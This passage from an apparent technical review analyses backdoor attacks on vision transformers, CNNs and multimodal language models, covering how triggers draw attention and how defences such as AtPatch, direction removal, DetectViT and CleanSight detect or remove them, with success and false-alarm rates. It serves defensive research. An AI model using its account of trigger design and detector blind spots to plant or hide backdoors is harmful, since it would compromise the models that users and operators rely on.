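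Image size and content also affect the result. An enlarged CIFAR-10 photograph usually shows one centred object and has little detail, so few other features compete with a black square in the corner. More features compete with the square in ImageNet photographs, which often contain several objects and a busy background.

Finally, the studies differ in how precisely the heatmap must locate the trigger. In Abad and colleagues' images, ResNet-152 has a grid of only 4 by 4 cells, each 32 pixels wide. A heatmap that highlighted exactly the right cell would have an IoU of only about 0.1 with a 10-pixel trigger, but a reader would see a clear hit. Februus can cover a generous area and repair it afterwards, while Subramanya and colleagues had a single 30 by 30 square to place. However, their method failed by much more than the grid can account for, so precision is at most part of the explanation.

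To separate the effect of architecture from these factors, researchers would need to test every combination of them. They could plant either a visible or a hidden trigger of the same size in ResNet50 and ViT-Base on ImageNet, with the encoder either frozen or trained. In all eight cases, they could look for the trigger by masking parts of the image and observing how the output changes, which works the same way for both networks. None of the studies discussed here did this.

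Their results cover some of the eight cases, though with different methods. The two architectures look similar with visible triggers. Lin and colleagues could undo the attack in ResNet-50 with Grad-CAM, and blocking almost always stopped a BadNets patch in a ViT-Base fine-tuned on ImageNet. The vision transformer has a clear advantage when the trigger is hidden and the encoder is frozen, but blocking did little against the same attack in the PASTA study's fine-tuned ViT-Base. The evidence that triggers are harder to find in convolutional networks than in transformers therefore comes largely from one set-up.

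### What happens when the trigger moves

A backdoor in a convolutional network often stops working when the trigger moves. In theory, it should work wherever the trigger appears, because a convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere and average pooling discards the location of the response.

Koffas, Picek and Conti (2022), in *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling*, trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without average pooling. The trigger was a random 8-by-8-pixel pattern in the upper left corner, the middle or the lower right corner. Both versions reached a success rate of 90% or more only when the trigger stayed where it had been during training. With pooling, success in a new place rose slightly in three cases, to 33%, and poisoning more images hardly helped. In a larger network for recognizing spoken words, however, pooling made the backdoor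 work wherever the trigger tone occurred in the recording.

Abad and colleagues explain the result by citing earlier evidence that convolutional networks can use a feature's absolute position. Networks could do this, for example, by using the zeros that many of them add around the edge of the image. A filter next to the edge covers both the trigger and these zeros, while the same trigger in the middle has different values around it. This explanation is more plausible than that of Koffas and colleagues, who suggest that the convolutional layers of deeper image networks have already discarded spatial information before pooling. A network without spatial information should respond to the trigger everywhere, which is hard to reconcile with the result.

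In the PASTA study, Liu and colleagues trained convolutional networks and vision transformers with the trigger in a single place, then tested each network with the trigger in many places and averaged the success rates. For the transformers, the trigger either replaced the pixels of one image patch or was added to them as a fainter pattern.

| Network and images | Trigger | Place in training | Average success |
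|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 3 × 3 pixels | Top left or centre | about 10% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 3 × 3 pixels | Top left | 5.04% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 9 × 9 pixels | Top left | 7.52% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 16 × 16 pixels, added | Centre | 79.76% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 16 × 16 pixels, replacing | Centre | 99.30% |

The figure for the small network is no better than chance, since about 10% of CIFAR-10 images belong to the target class anyway. In ResNet-18, Liu and colleagues moved the larger trigger only up to 30 steps in each direction, and the attack already failed at most of those positions.

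The tests behind this contrast were not equally hard. The trigger moved one pixel at a time in the convolutional networks but 16 pixels at a time in the transformer, where it always filled exactly one image patch and so gave the network the same patch content every time. Smaller steps would have split the trigger between patches. The triggers for ResNet-18 were also much smaller and started in a corner, which was a poor starting position in the transformer too. When Liu and colleagues trained the transformer with the fainter trigger in the top left patch, the attack worked well only in that patch's row and column.

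Not all patch triggers work across the image in a transformer, either. An ordinary BadNets patch in ViT-Base had an average success rate across positions of 1.17% on ImageNet and at most 14.54% on the other three datasets. The ImageNet average is what a trigger would achieve if it always worked in about two of the 196 patches and never in the rest. BadViT's attention-optimized trigger, in contrast, averaged more than 99.8% on every dataset. The trigger and its position during training seem to affect how much a backdoor depends on position at least as much as the architecture does.

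## Interventions that test whether attention carries the backdoor

To find out whether attention carries the backdoor, researchers have to intervene and check whether the attack still works. An attention map can show that the class token attends to a trigger while the model predicts the attacker's class, but this is only a correlation. The trigger's value vector may contribute little to that prediction, or the trigger may affect it through other tokens. A trigger with unusual pixels might also draw attention in a model that has no backdoor.

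*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses, to be tested by removing heads and measuring the effect. These tests can also mislead. According to *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), the intervention must remove only its target, the outcome measure must not be stuck near its floor or ceiling, and the effect must exceed that of matched controls on data not used to choose the heads. It is easy to remove more than the target by accident. For example, zeroing one head's channels after the layer has combined its heads removes a mixture of all of them.

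### Taking attention away from the trigger

In the MNIST model whose trigger received 71% of the attention, Weng and colleagues took 100 images on which a BadNets attack had succeeded and set the trigger's columns of the attention matrix to zero. A column holds the weights that all tokens give to one token, so this stops the other tokens from gathering anything from the trigger. The attack then worked on only 3 of the 100 images. When they instead zeroed the columns of the other tokens, one at a time, it worked on 99.3 images on average.

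This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the outcome was almost guaranteed. Attention is the only operation that moves information between tokens, so zeroing a token's column in every layer is nearly the same as cutting that patch out of the image. A backdoor that depends on the trigger should then fail whether the trigger had received 71% of the attention or 1%. Weng and colleagues do not state in how many layers they zeroed the columns. The control was also much milder than the intervention, because all the other tokens together held only 29% of the attention.

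A better test would leave the trigger in place but give it a normal amount of attention. AtPatch, Weng and colleagues' defence, does roughly this at inference. A small detector network flags columns with abnormal attention. AtPatch replaces each flagged column with its average over clean images, then scales up the other weights so that each row again sums to 1. If a trigger holds 71% of a token's attention and the clean average for its position is 2%, the other weights grow by a factor of 0.98/0.29, or about 3.4.

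Weng and colleagues tried three attacks on each of three transformers, which classified MNIST digits, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. AtPatch lowered the average attack success rate from 98.83% to 0.46%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed (from 88.92% to 88.85%).

Two variants show that AtPatch's choice of columns and its rescaling both matter. When AtPatch changed one to three random columns instead of the flagged ones, one of the MNIST attacks still succeeded 89.3% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the full method. When it replaced the flagged columns but did not rescale the others, BadNets attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded 22.37% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the full method. Weng and colleagues explain that the trigger still stands out without rescaling. In the example above, the trigger would have a weight of 2% and the other weights would add up to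 only 29%, so the trigger's share of the total would be about 6%, three times the normal level.

These results suggest that the backdoor needs more than a normal amount of attention on the trigger, but the normal amount depends on the trigger's position. The corners of a digit image are usually empty, and if the model gives them almost no attention, replacing a corner's attention column with its clean average nearly deletes the patch. Lowering the trigger's share of attention in steps, say from 70% to 30%, 10% and 2%, would show how much the backdoor needs. Weng and colleagues do not report such a test, and all their image models had only ten classes.

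AtPatch's detector also has to be trained on approximate reconstructions of the trigger, which an existing method finds by searching for the smallest pattern that makes the model classify images as a suspected target class. If the model acquires a new backdoor, the detector needs new examples. The detector wrongly flagged between 2% and 8% of clean attention maps in the three image settings for which Weng and colleagues report error rates.

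Making a head's attention uniform also avoids deleting the trigger, since every token keeps an equal share. The language-model study *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) did this to one head at a time in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the layers most important to the backdoor, changing a single head cut attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. This is closer to a test of concentration, because the head can still gather information from the trigger but no longer gives it extra weight. The vision studies discussed here did not include this experiment, though it would be straightforward to run on a vision transformer.

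### Replacing attention with fixed mixing

Subramanya and colleagues removed attention from the architecture altogether. They trained two versions of ViT-Small on ImageNet from scratch, one with ordinary attention and one in which layers from ResMLP, a network without attention, mixed the image patches. A simplified mixing layer computes

oᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector of token j. The network learns the weights Mᵢⱼ during training, after which they are the same for every image. A trigger therefore gets the weight that belongs to its position and cannot raise it, as it could with softmax attention.

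Subramanya and colleagues then planted backdoors in both networks by training only the classification head. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | With attention | With fixed mixing | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 69.0 | 54.4 | 21% |
| Hidden trigger | 56.2 | 37.4 | 33% |
| WaNet | 27.4 | 20.4 | 26% |
| Mean | 50.86 | 37.40 | 26% |

More than half of the BadNets attacks worked without attention, so a backdoor evidently doesn't require it. Attention does seem to help, though. Subramanya and colleagues suggest that fixed mixing weights make it harder for a few trigger tokens to dominate the features.

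The WaNet result fits that explanation poorly. WaNet warps the whole image, so no small set of trigger tokens could dominate, yet its success rate fell by about the same proportion as the others. Fixed mixing may instead have produced poorer features. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 78.19% to 72.65%, and a network that extracts less from an image might be worse at picking up triggers too.

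However, lower accuracy does not always mean a weaker backdoor. The original ResMLP was more accurate than the modified ViT-Small, at 74.78%, but its mean attack success was 11 points lower, at 26.0%. Neither network has attention, yet this gap is almost as large as the 13-point gap that Subramanya and colleagues attribute to attention. The two networks differ in other ways, including how they normalize vectors and whether they have a class token. With only one network of each kind, it is hard to tell how much of the 13 points comes from attention.

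### A direction that switches the backdoor on and off

Karayalçin and colleagues changed the vectors inside the network and let the attention weights change in response. They used ViT-Base models from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks, and assumed full knowledge of each trigger. They call the average difference between a model's vectors for triggered and clean images the trigger direction. They added this direction to the vectors of clean images to activate the backdoor and subtracted it from those of triggered images to deactivate it, first for the class token alone and then for all tokens together. For each model, they chose the layer at which the effect increased most over the previous layer. Across the 33 models whose attacks originally worked at least 90% of the time, adding the direction made the models assign 93.7% of clean images to the target class with all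 tokens and 67.6% with the class token alone. Subtraction was less effective, restoring the correct label on 53.8% of triggered images with all tokens and 21.3% with the class token alone.

They then removed the direction from the network's weights. With r̂ as the direction scaled to length 1, each matrix W that writes into the token vectors becomes

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

Multiplying both sides by r̂ᵀ gives zero on the right, because r̂ᵀr̂ = 1. The new matrix's output therefore has no component along the trigger direction, and its components at right angles to that direction are unchanged. Karayalçin and colleagues changed the initial embedding and the output matrices of all attention and fully connected layers in this way. The table shows the averages before and after, in per cent.

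| Dataset | Models | Attack success | Triggered images classified correctly | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 → 0.3 | 2.3 → 84.6 | 95.4 → 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 → 15.9 | 2.6 → 51.4 | 78.6 → 78.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 56.4 | 70.7 → 70.4 |
| All | 33 | 97.7 → 6.7 | 2.1 → 64.7 | 82.8 → 82.0 |

The blended overlay on CIFAR-100 was the exception, and it accounts for the higher average there. With 5% of the training images poisoned, its success rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%. The success rate of every other attack fell below 5%.

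But a direction computed this way can contain more than the trigger. In later layers, the model has begun to classify a triggered image as the target class, so the average difference also includes features of that class. Removing the direction could stop the attack by making the model unable to predict that class. The appendix gives recall (the percentage of a class's clean images that the model still classifies correctly) for what appears to be the target class. In a CIFAR-100 model with a TrojanNN backdoor, which uses a computed patch, recall fell from 90% to 0%. Losing one class out of 100 can lower overall accuracy by at most 1 point, so the loss would barely show in the table's last column.

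In other models, the removal was much more selective. On Tiny ImageNet with 10% poisoning, the TrojanNN attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 0.8%, and recall only from 92% to 88%. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning, the success rate of a BadNets patch fell from 78.7% to 0%, and recall from 91% to 70%. These cases are good evidence that one direction can carry most of a backdoor's effect without being identical to the target class.

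### When the trigger reaches the class token

The same directions can be used to track when trigger information reaches the class token. The sharp rise over two or three layers comes earlier for faint triggers such as WaNet and SSBA than for static ones such as a BadNets patch. In one DeiT-S, the rise came only in the last few layers for BadNets but began around the middle of the network for WaNet.

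Since nothing else moves information between tokens, attention must have brought the trigger's information to the class token. That doesn't mean that attention was concentrated. Suppose that in one head the value vector of patch i contains an amount bᵢ of the trigger direction. The class token then receives

Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ

where aᵢ is its attention weight on that patch. If every image patch contains the same amount b, the class token receives about b however its attention is spread, because the weights add up to 1. If only one patch contains b, the class token receives b/196 when attention is even and b/2 when the patch holds half of it, which is 98 times as much. A patch trigger therefore needs either concentrated attention or a very strong signal in its own vector, while a faint trigger in every patch needs neither.

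This may partly explain why faint triggers arrive earlier. Karayalçin and colleagues offer another explanation, that the model can detect a small disturbance in each token separately. A static pattern takes more processing because its parts look different and the model has to recognize each one in its own place. This would also explain why blended overlays resemble BadNets patches in these tests even though the overlays cover the whole image.

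An intervention on WaNet supports the idea that its signal is spread out. On ViT-Base, Subramanya and colleagues lowered WaNet's success rate from 41.8% to 36.0% by covering the brightest region of the heatmap, and to 39.6% by covering a random region. Most of the WaNet attacks that had worked before still worked with the brightest region covered, whereas the same defence had stopped most of the hidden-trigger attacks.

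Karayalçin and colleagues found the same contrast between faint triggers and patches in two further tests. In one, they computed tiny changes to clean images that made the model misclassify them, and compared the resulting change in the class token with the trigger direction. On CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, for images that ended up in the target class, the average cosine similarity was between 0.65 and 0.87 from the sixth layer on in the models backdoored with WaNet and BPP, another nearly invisible attack. A similarity of 1 would mean the same direction. For BadNets, it was at most 0.1 until the eleventh layer, where it reached 0.29. So small pixel changes can imitate a faint trigger inside the network, but when the trigger is a visible patch, they mostly reach the target class without moving the class token far along the trigger direction.

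The other test looked for backdoors using only the model's weights. For each class, it measured how strongly the early layers' output weights aligned with that class's weights in the classification head. WaNet and BPP were easy to detect and SSBA was borderline, but the test failed on TrojanNN's patch.

Karayalçin and colleagues did not measure attention maps, so their study shows when the trigger's information reaches the class token but not how much attention the trigger received. Because the BackdoorBench models are public, other researchers could measure the trigger's share of attention in the layers where the rise occurs.

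### Triggers that draw attention in a clean encoder

A trigger can disturb attention even if the attacker never changes the encoder. *TrojViT* (Zheng, Lou and Jiang, 2022) starts with a trained clean model and computes a trigger that attracts attention and pushes the prediction toward the target class. It then changes a few of the model's weights, which an attacker could do by flipping bits in memory. Changing 213 of DeiT-S's 22 million weights was enough.

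The paper is not entirely clear about which weights change. One passage places them in the last attention layer and the classification head, another in the head alone. The attack alters 384 weights in DeiT-S before a final step reduces that number. The head uses exactly 384 weights to compute one class score, which suggests that only the head changes. In their DetectViT study, Huang and colleagues also describe TrojViT as leaving the encoder unmodified. If only the head changes, the triggered image produces the same attention weights before and after the attack, as it did in the localization study, where the encoder was frozen.

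Even so, DetectViT flagged 90.8% of TrojViT's triggered images using only the model's attention. Poisoning could not have caused the attention pattern it detected, so the trigger's pixels must have caused it. Huang and colleagues compare the effect to that of adversarial examples, which are inputs computed to mislead a model that has no backdoor.

TrojViT's triggers mislead clean models to some extent. The table shows how often the trigger produced the target class on ImageNet before and after Zheng and colleagues changed the weights.

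| Model | Image patches in the trigger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 4 | 38.98% | 99.94% |
| DeiT-S | 9 | 31.23% | 99.96% |
| DeiT-B | 9 | 6.12% | 98.98% |
| ViT-Base | 9 | 6.67% | 98.82% |

In the two smaller models, the trigger produced about a third of the effect on predictions even without a backdoor. In the larger ones, nearly all of the effect came from the changed weights. This comparison separates the trigger's influence on predictions from the attack's, but Zheng and colleagues did not make it for attention.

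An ablation on DeiT-S tested how much the trigger's ability to attract attention contributes to the attack. A trigger computed only to favour the target class still succeeded 96.84% of the time. Adding the attention objective raised the success rate to 99.98% and clean accuracy from 77.49% to 79.23%. The small gain does not show that attention was unimportant, because a trigger computed to change the prediction may attract attention anyway.

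Work on adversarial patches shows more clearly how clean transformers react. An adversarial patch is a small image region whose pixels an attacker computes to cause errors in an ordinary model, without poisoning its training. Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, found that a 16-by-16-pixel patch in the corner could draw most of a clean transformer's attention. It lowered ViT-Base's accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images from 85.0% to 0.1%. A patch computed only to cause errors, without targeting attention, lowered it to 3.1%. For DeiT-B, a model of the same size with different training, the attention-targeting patch lowered accuracy from 82.0% to 13.1%, and the other patch lowered it to 16.8%.

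The strongest result in that study comes from DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs using convolutional layers followed by a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues computed a patch to attract attention in the first transformer layer, without regard to the network's output. In one version of DETR, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image reduced the detection score from 54.41 to 2.05. In another version, the same kind of patch reduced it only from 53.00 to 29.52. Attracting attention can therefore be enough to make a clean model fail, but how badly it fails depends on the model.

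Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that a single adversarial patch fooled DeiT-S on 61.5% of images and a ResNet50 with the same training recipe on 30.6%. Attention rollout maps showed that the patch drew the transformer's attention. Gu et al. also corrupted patches with natural disturbances, such as those in standard robustness tests. DeiT attended less to these patches when they covered the main object, and otherwise kept attending to the object. With 32 of the 196 patches corrupted this way, DeiT-S misclassified 1.8% of the images and ResNet50 3.7%.

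A patch therefore attracts attention only if its key matches the queries; looking out of place is not enough. An attacker can compute pixels that produce such a key, so for attention-optimized triggers such as TrojViT's, a bright spot on the attention map may be unrelated to poisoned training. An ordinary coloured square lies somewhere between an adversarial patch and a corrupted one, and these experiments do not establish how much attention a clean model would give it.

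Gu, Tresp and Qin also reduced concentration directly by dividing the attention scores by a temperature before the softmax, which evens out the weights. At a temperature of 2, a patch whose score exceeds each of 195 others by 7.5 would have its share of attention fall from 90% to 18%. They report that this smoothing makes transformers more robust to adversarial patches. It would also be a useful test for backdoors, because it leaves the trigger in the image and reduces only its ability to dominate attention.

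### The same triggered image in a clean and a poisoned model

To separate the trigger's effect on attention from that of poisoned training, researchers need four measurements. They would take one photograph with and without the trigger, run both versions through a clean and a poisoned model, and record the share of class-token attention that falls on the trigger's patches. The contribution of the training is

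(poisoned, with trigger − poisoned, without) − (clean, with trigger − clean, without)

Suppose the trigger's region receives 2% of the attention in both the clean and poisoned models when the trigger is absent, and adding the trigger raises this to 10% in the clean model and 40% in the poisoned one. The trigger's appearance would then account for 8 points of the poisoned model's increase, and training on poisoned data for the other 30. If the clean model's share also rose to 40%, the trigger's appearance alone would explain the concentration, and a defender could expect false alarms from harmless stickers that look similar.

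Comparing raw attention between a backdoored model and a clean one only makes sense if the attacker has trained the encoder. The clean model should start from the same pretrained weights and go through the same training on unpoisoned data, so that the general effects of fine-tuning are not mistaken for effects of the backdoor.

Lyu and colleagues came closest. They found ten times as many hijacking heads in backdoored MNIST models as in clean ones, which suggests that poisoned training increases the effect, at least for small images and simple shapes. But they compared groups of models and did not measure the class token's attention. None of the ImageNet studies discussed here reports the four measurements for an ordinary patch trigger and a trained encoder.

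## Detecting triggered images from their attention patterns

Flagging a triggered image is simpler than locating its trigger because the defender only needs a yes-or-no decision. Flagging can also work for overlays that have no particular location. A detector leaves most images unchanged, but its main risk is false alarms, in which it rejects clean ones. Blacking out the region with the most attention instead alters every image and slightly lowers accuracy. Both tasks concern individual images, whereas *EntropyScan* (2026) uses the entropy of visual attention to test whether a whole model has a backdoor.

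### How DetectViT scores an image

DetectViT, which Huang and colleagues designed for vision transformers, compares attention heads with each other instead of measuring how much attention any one patch receives. On a clean image, different heads tend to attend to different regions and to spread their attention about equally widely. A prominent patch trigger makes nearly all the heads in a layer attend to the same place. A faint overlay trigger affects the heads unevenly, so some attend to almost the whole image and others to only a few patches.

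For each head h, DetectViT takes the class token's attention weights on the image patches and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives a vector aₕ. It then computes the cosine similarity of every pair of heads in the layer and averages the results:

sim(h, k) = (aₕ · aₖ) / (‖aₕ‖ ‖aₖ‖)

A similarity of 1 means that two heads distribute their attention identically, and 0 means that they attend to entirely different patches. The other score uses entropy, the measure of how widely attention is spread. If Eₕ is the entropy of head h and Ē the average over the layer's n heads, the score is the variance

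v = (1/n) Σₕ (Eₕ − Ē)²

DetectViT keeps each score's highest value across all layers, so a trigger that takes over attention only in the last few layers can still produce a high score.

The table shows how the scores work in a single layer with three heads and four patches. The patch trigger is in patch 4, and the overlay trigger covers all four patches.

| Image | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Mean similarity | Entropy variance |
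|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Patch trigger | 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.05, 0.8 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Overlay | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

In the clean image, the attention vectors of any two heads have a dot product of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.16. Each vector has a squared length of 0.52, so the similarity is 0.16/0.52, or 0.31. With the patch trigger, all three heads give patch 4 a large weight, which brings the similarity close to 1. The overlay barely changes the similarity, but head 1 has an entropy of 1.39 and the other two only 0.17, which raises the variance.

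High similarity alone does not show that attention is concentrated, because three heads that all spread their attention evenly would also score 1. Clean images can also score high in practice. In the layer where the score peaked, clean images averaged 0.84 and triggered images 1.00 in a model with a BadViT backdoor. In a model with a TrojViT backdoor, the gap was small, with averages of 0.93 for clean images and 0.98 for triggered ones.

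To set the thresholds, DetectViT scores 128 clean images, which need not resemble the ones the system will receive. By default, they come from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. Each threshold is the average score plus three standard deviations, and DetectViT flags an image if either score exceeds its threshold. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 0.13% of clean images would exceed each threshold.

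The defender doesn't need the training data or any knowledge of the trigger. The model already computes the attention weights, so computing the scores adds almost nothing to its running time. DetectViT took between 0.012 and 0.023 seconds per image, including the time to run the model.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Huang and colleagues tested DetectViT on four main attacks. BadViT and TrojViT targeted two sizes of DeiT. BadCLIP used a computed patch to attack CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and BadVision used a computed overlay to attack the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5. In each test, 5% of the images carried the trigger.

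Each cell in the last three columns gives the percentage of triggered images that DetectViT flagged, followed by the percentage of clean images it wrongly flagged.

| Attack | Triggered and clean images | Both scores | Similarity only | Entropy variance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 458 and 8,686 | 100 / 1.58 | 100 / 0.54 | 80.35 / 1.06 |
| TrojViT | 500 and 9,500 | 90.8 / 5.94 | 90.4 / 4.22 | 44.2 / 1.76 |
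| BadCLIP | 2,500 and 47,500 | 100 / 0.17 | 100 / 0.02 | 89.52 / 0.16 |
| BadVision | 100 and 1,900 | 96 / 3.00 | 0 / 0 | 96 / 3.00 |

Similarity alone is almost enough to detect triggered images from the three patch attacks. Adding entropy variance caught only two more, both from TrojViT, and nearly tripled the false-alarm rate on BadViT. But similarity caught none of the BadVision images, so a defender who doesn't know the type of trigger needs both scores, despite the extra false alarms.

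DetectViT did better overall than the five other detectors in the comparison. For example, BackdoorIDS, the masking method from the same group, matched DetectViT's 96% on BadVision but wrongly flagged 16% of clean images. It also caught only 5% of TrojViT's triggered images. BackdoorIDS examines only the encoder's output, so it misses a backdoor in the classification head.

The false-alarm rates are mostly well above what the three-sigma rule predicts, and the choice of calibration images seems to be the main reason. In the TrojViT model, only 0.91% of clean test images had a similarity score more than three standard deviations above or below the test images' own average, but similarity wrongly flagged 4.22% with the threshold from iNaturalist. For BadVision's entropy variance, the corresponding figures are 0.32% and 3.00%. Clean images therefore have few extreme scores, but the average or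 spread of their scores differs between photograph collections.

Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with six other calibration sources. Detection rates hardly depended on the source, but false alarms varied much more. With 128 images each time, detection stayed at 100% for BadViT and BadCLIP and ranged from 89.2% to 93.0% for TrojViT and from 91% to 97% for BadVision.

| Attack | False alarms with iNaturalist | Lowest of seven sources | Highest of seven sources |
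|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 1.58% | 1.58% (iNaturalist) | 9.39% (Food101) |
| TrojViT | 5.94% | 3.66% (Flowers102) | 13.73% (PASCAL VOC) |
| BadCLIP | 0.17% | 0.17% (iNaturalist) | 8.52% (Food101) |
| BadVision | 3.00% | 0.16% (PASCAL VOC) | 5.84% (Flowers102) |

The 0.17% for BadCLIP is a best case, since every other source gave at least 2.65%. No source was best for all four models, and the best one for TrojViT was the worst for BadVision. Huang and colleagues report that results become stable at 32 or 64 calibration images, but using 128 iNaturalist images instead of 64 lowered TrojViT's false-alarm rate from 13.82% to 5.94%.

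A company running an image classifier could avoid much of this problem by calibrating on clean images from its own users, if it has some it trusts. It would also need to measure the false-alarm rate on new images. The BadViT test used all 9,144 photographs in Caltech-101, the dataset used to fine-tune the model, so the 1.58% was probably measured partly on images the model had already seen.

### Has anyone tested it on an ordinary patch?

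BadViT and TrojViT optimize their triggers for attention, which makes them favourable cases for a detector that relies on attention. BadCLIP also computes its patch, but to manipulate how the model represents images and text. None of the three attacks shows how DetectViT would handle a plain coloured square.

Huang and colleagues tested five more attacks, again calibrating on 128 iNaturalist images. BadEncoder and DRUPE put backdoors into encoders trained on unlabeled images. Label-Consistent keeps the correct labels on its poisoned images, Low-Frequency hides the trigger in the image's frequencies, and Blended-Optimized uses a computed overlay.

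| Attack | Model | Triggered images flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ViT-T, trained without labels | 99.37% | 5.33% |
| DRUPE | ViT-T, trained without labels | 95.57% | 4.42% |
| Label-Consistent | ViT-S | 94.00% | 6.52% |
| Low-Frequency | ViT-S | 93.40% | 7.11% |
| Blended-Optimized | CLIP | 99.08% | 0.64% |

DetectViT therefore also detects triggers that weren't designed to attract attention. A trigger's appearance doesn't reliably predict which score will detect it. DRUPE, for example, uses a patch, yet entropy variance caught almost all of its images. The attack is designed to make triggered images look statistically normal to the encoder, which keeps the similarity between heads low but makes the heads' entropies more uneven.

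But none of the nine attacks is a plain BadNets patch in a vision transformer trained with labels, which is the simplest case and the starting point for most other studies. The closest is Label-Consistent on ViT-S. This omission matters because BadNets changed attention far less than attention-optimized triggers did in Wang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, and it might not make the heads agree much more than they do on clean images.

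Some indirect evidence suggests that agreement between attention heads is a more general sign of a backdoor. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports unusually similar attention heads in backdoored language models when the trigger appears, but text triggers are too different from image patches for this result to predict a detection rate. Testing DetectViT on the BadNets models in BackdoorBench would settle the question.

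In Huang and colleagues' stress tests, one attack succeeded on 35% of triggered images while DetectViT flagged none of them, even though they call their two signals unavoidable fingerprints of backdoors in vision transformers. They acknowledge that DetectViT cannot detect backdoors triggered by natural features of an image instead of an added pattern, and that it may not work on transformers without a class token.

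### What a flag means when triggers are rare

If triggered images are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms even when its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a system receives 100,000 images and 1 in 1,000 carries a BadViT trigger. DetectViT would flag all 100 triggered images, but it would also flag 1.58% of the 99,900 clean ones, or about 1,578, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

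In Huang and colleagues' test, 5% of the images carried the trigger. At that rate, the detector would correctly flag 5,000 of 100,000 images and falsely flag about 1,501, so about 77% of its flags would be correct. The detector is the same in both cases, but there are now 50 times as many triggered images.

In general, if p is the share of images with a trigger, t the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

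share of flags that are correct = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

The table applies this formula to the four main attacks.

| Attack | 5% of images triggered | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 77% | 6% | 0.6% |
| TrojViT | 45% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| BadCLIP | 97% | 37% | 6% |
| BadVision | 63% | 3% | 0.3% |

If 1 in 1,000 images carries a trigger, the false-alarm rate must be about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct. None of the reported rates is that low when DetectViT uses both scores and is calibrated on 128 iNaturalist images. The calibration dataset can affect the false-alarm rate more than the attack does. Using Food101 instead of iNaturalist would lower the rate for BadCLIP from 37% to about 1%.

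Whether the detector is useful depends on what happens to flagged images. Automatically rejecting 1.6% of legitimate images might be acceptable in a photo-sorting app but not in a system that reads road signs. If flagged images were sent to a person instead, that person would have to check only about one image in 60, most of them harmless.

Another option is to run a slower test, such as BackdoorIDS, on flagged images only. On BadViT, BackdoorIDS catches 81% of triggered images and wrongly flags 9.7% of clean ones. If the two methods made their errors independently, requiring both to flag an image would raise the share of correct flags from 6% to about a third, but would miss about a fifth of the triggered images. But the errors may not be independent, because both methods could misclassify the same unusual photograph.

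### Attention between text and images

One can also look for signs of a trigger in the attention of multimodal language models such as LLaVA. An image encoder turns the picture into tokens, and a small adapter converts them into a form that a language model can use. The language model processes these tokens together with the text prompt and writes its answer one token at a time. The token that produces the next word attends to both the image and the prompt, so a trigger can draw attention away from the prompt. In an ordinary vision transformer, the class token has no text to attend to, so a trigger mainly takes attention from other parts of the image.

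Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, found that triggered images do draw attention away from the prompt, whether the trigger is a patch or an overlay. Their defence, CleanSight, measures this effect with the ratio

r = attention on all image tokens / attention on all prompt tokens

For example, if a head gives 10% of its attention to the image and 40% to the prompt, r is 0.25. If a trigger changes these shares to 30% and 20%, r rises to 1.5. Because r uses the total attention on the image, it can rise even if an overlay trigger leaves that attention widely spread.

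CleanSight computes r separately for each head in three middle layers, the 10th to the 12th in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where information from the image starts to affect the text. It then compares the ratios with their averages μᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ over 200 clean examples:

d = √(Σᵢ ((rᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)²)

CleanSight flags an input if its d is higher than that of 99% of the clean examples. In flagged inputs, it then finds every image token that receives more than a set amount of attention from any head, and removes those tokens from later layers.

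On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, CleanSight flagged all inputs with a BadNets patch, a blended overlay or the faint ISSBA pattern, and wrongly flagged 2–5% of clean inputs. Across six attacks and four datasets, it lowered attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B from at least 92% to at most 5%. On four sizes of the newer Qwen3-VL, it lowered attack success from 100% to 0% for all three triggers.

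These attacks were unusually strong because half of the 3,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. But CleanSight still flagged at least 97% of triggered inputs when Zhang and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the examples. At 0.1%, the model did not learn the backdoor.

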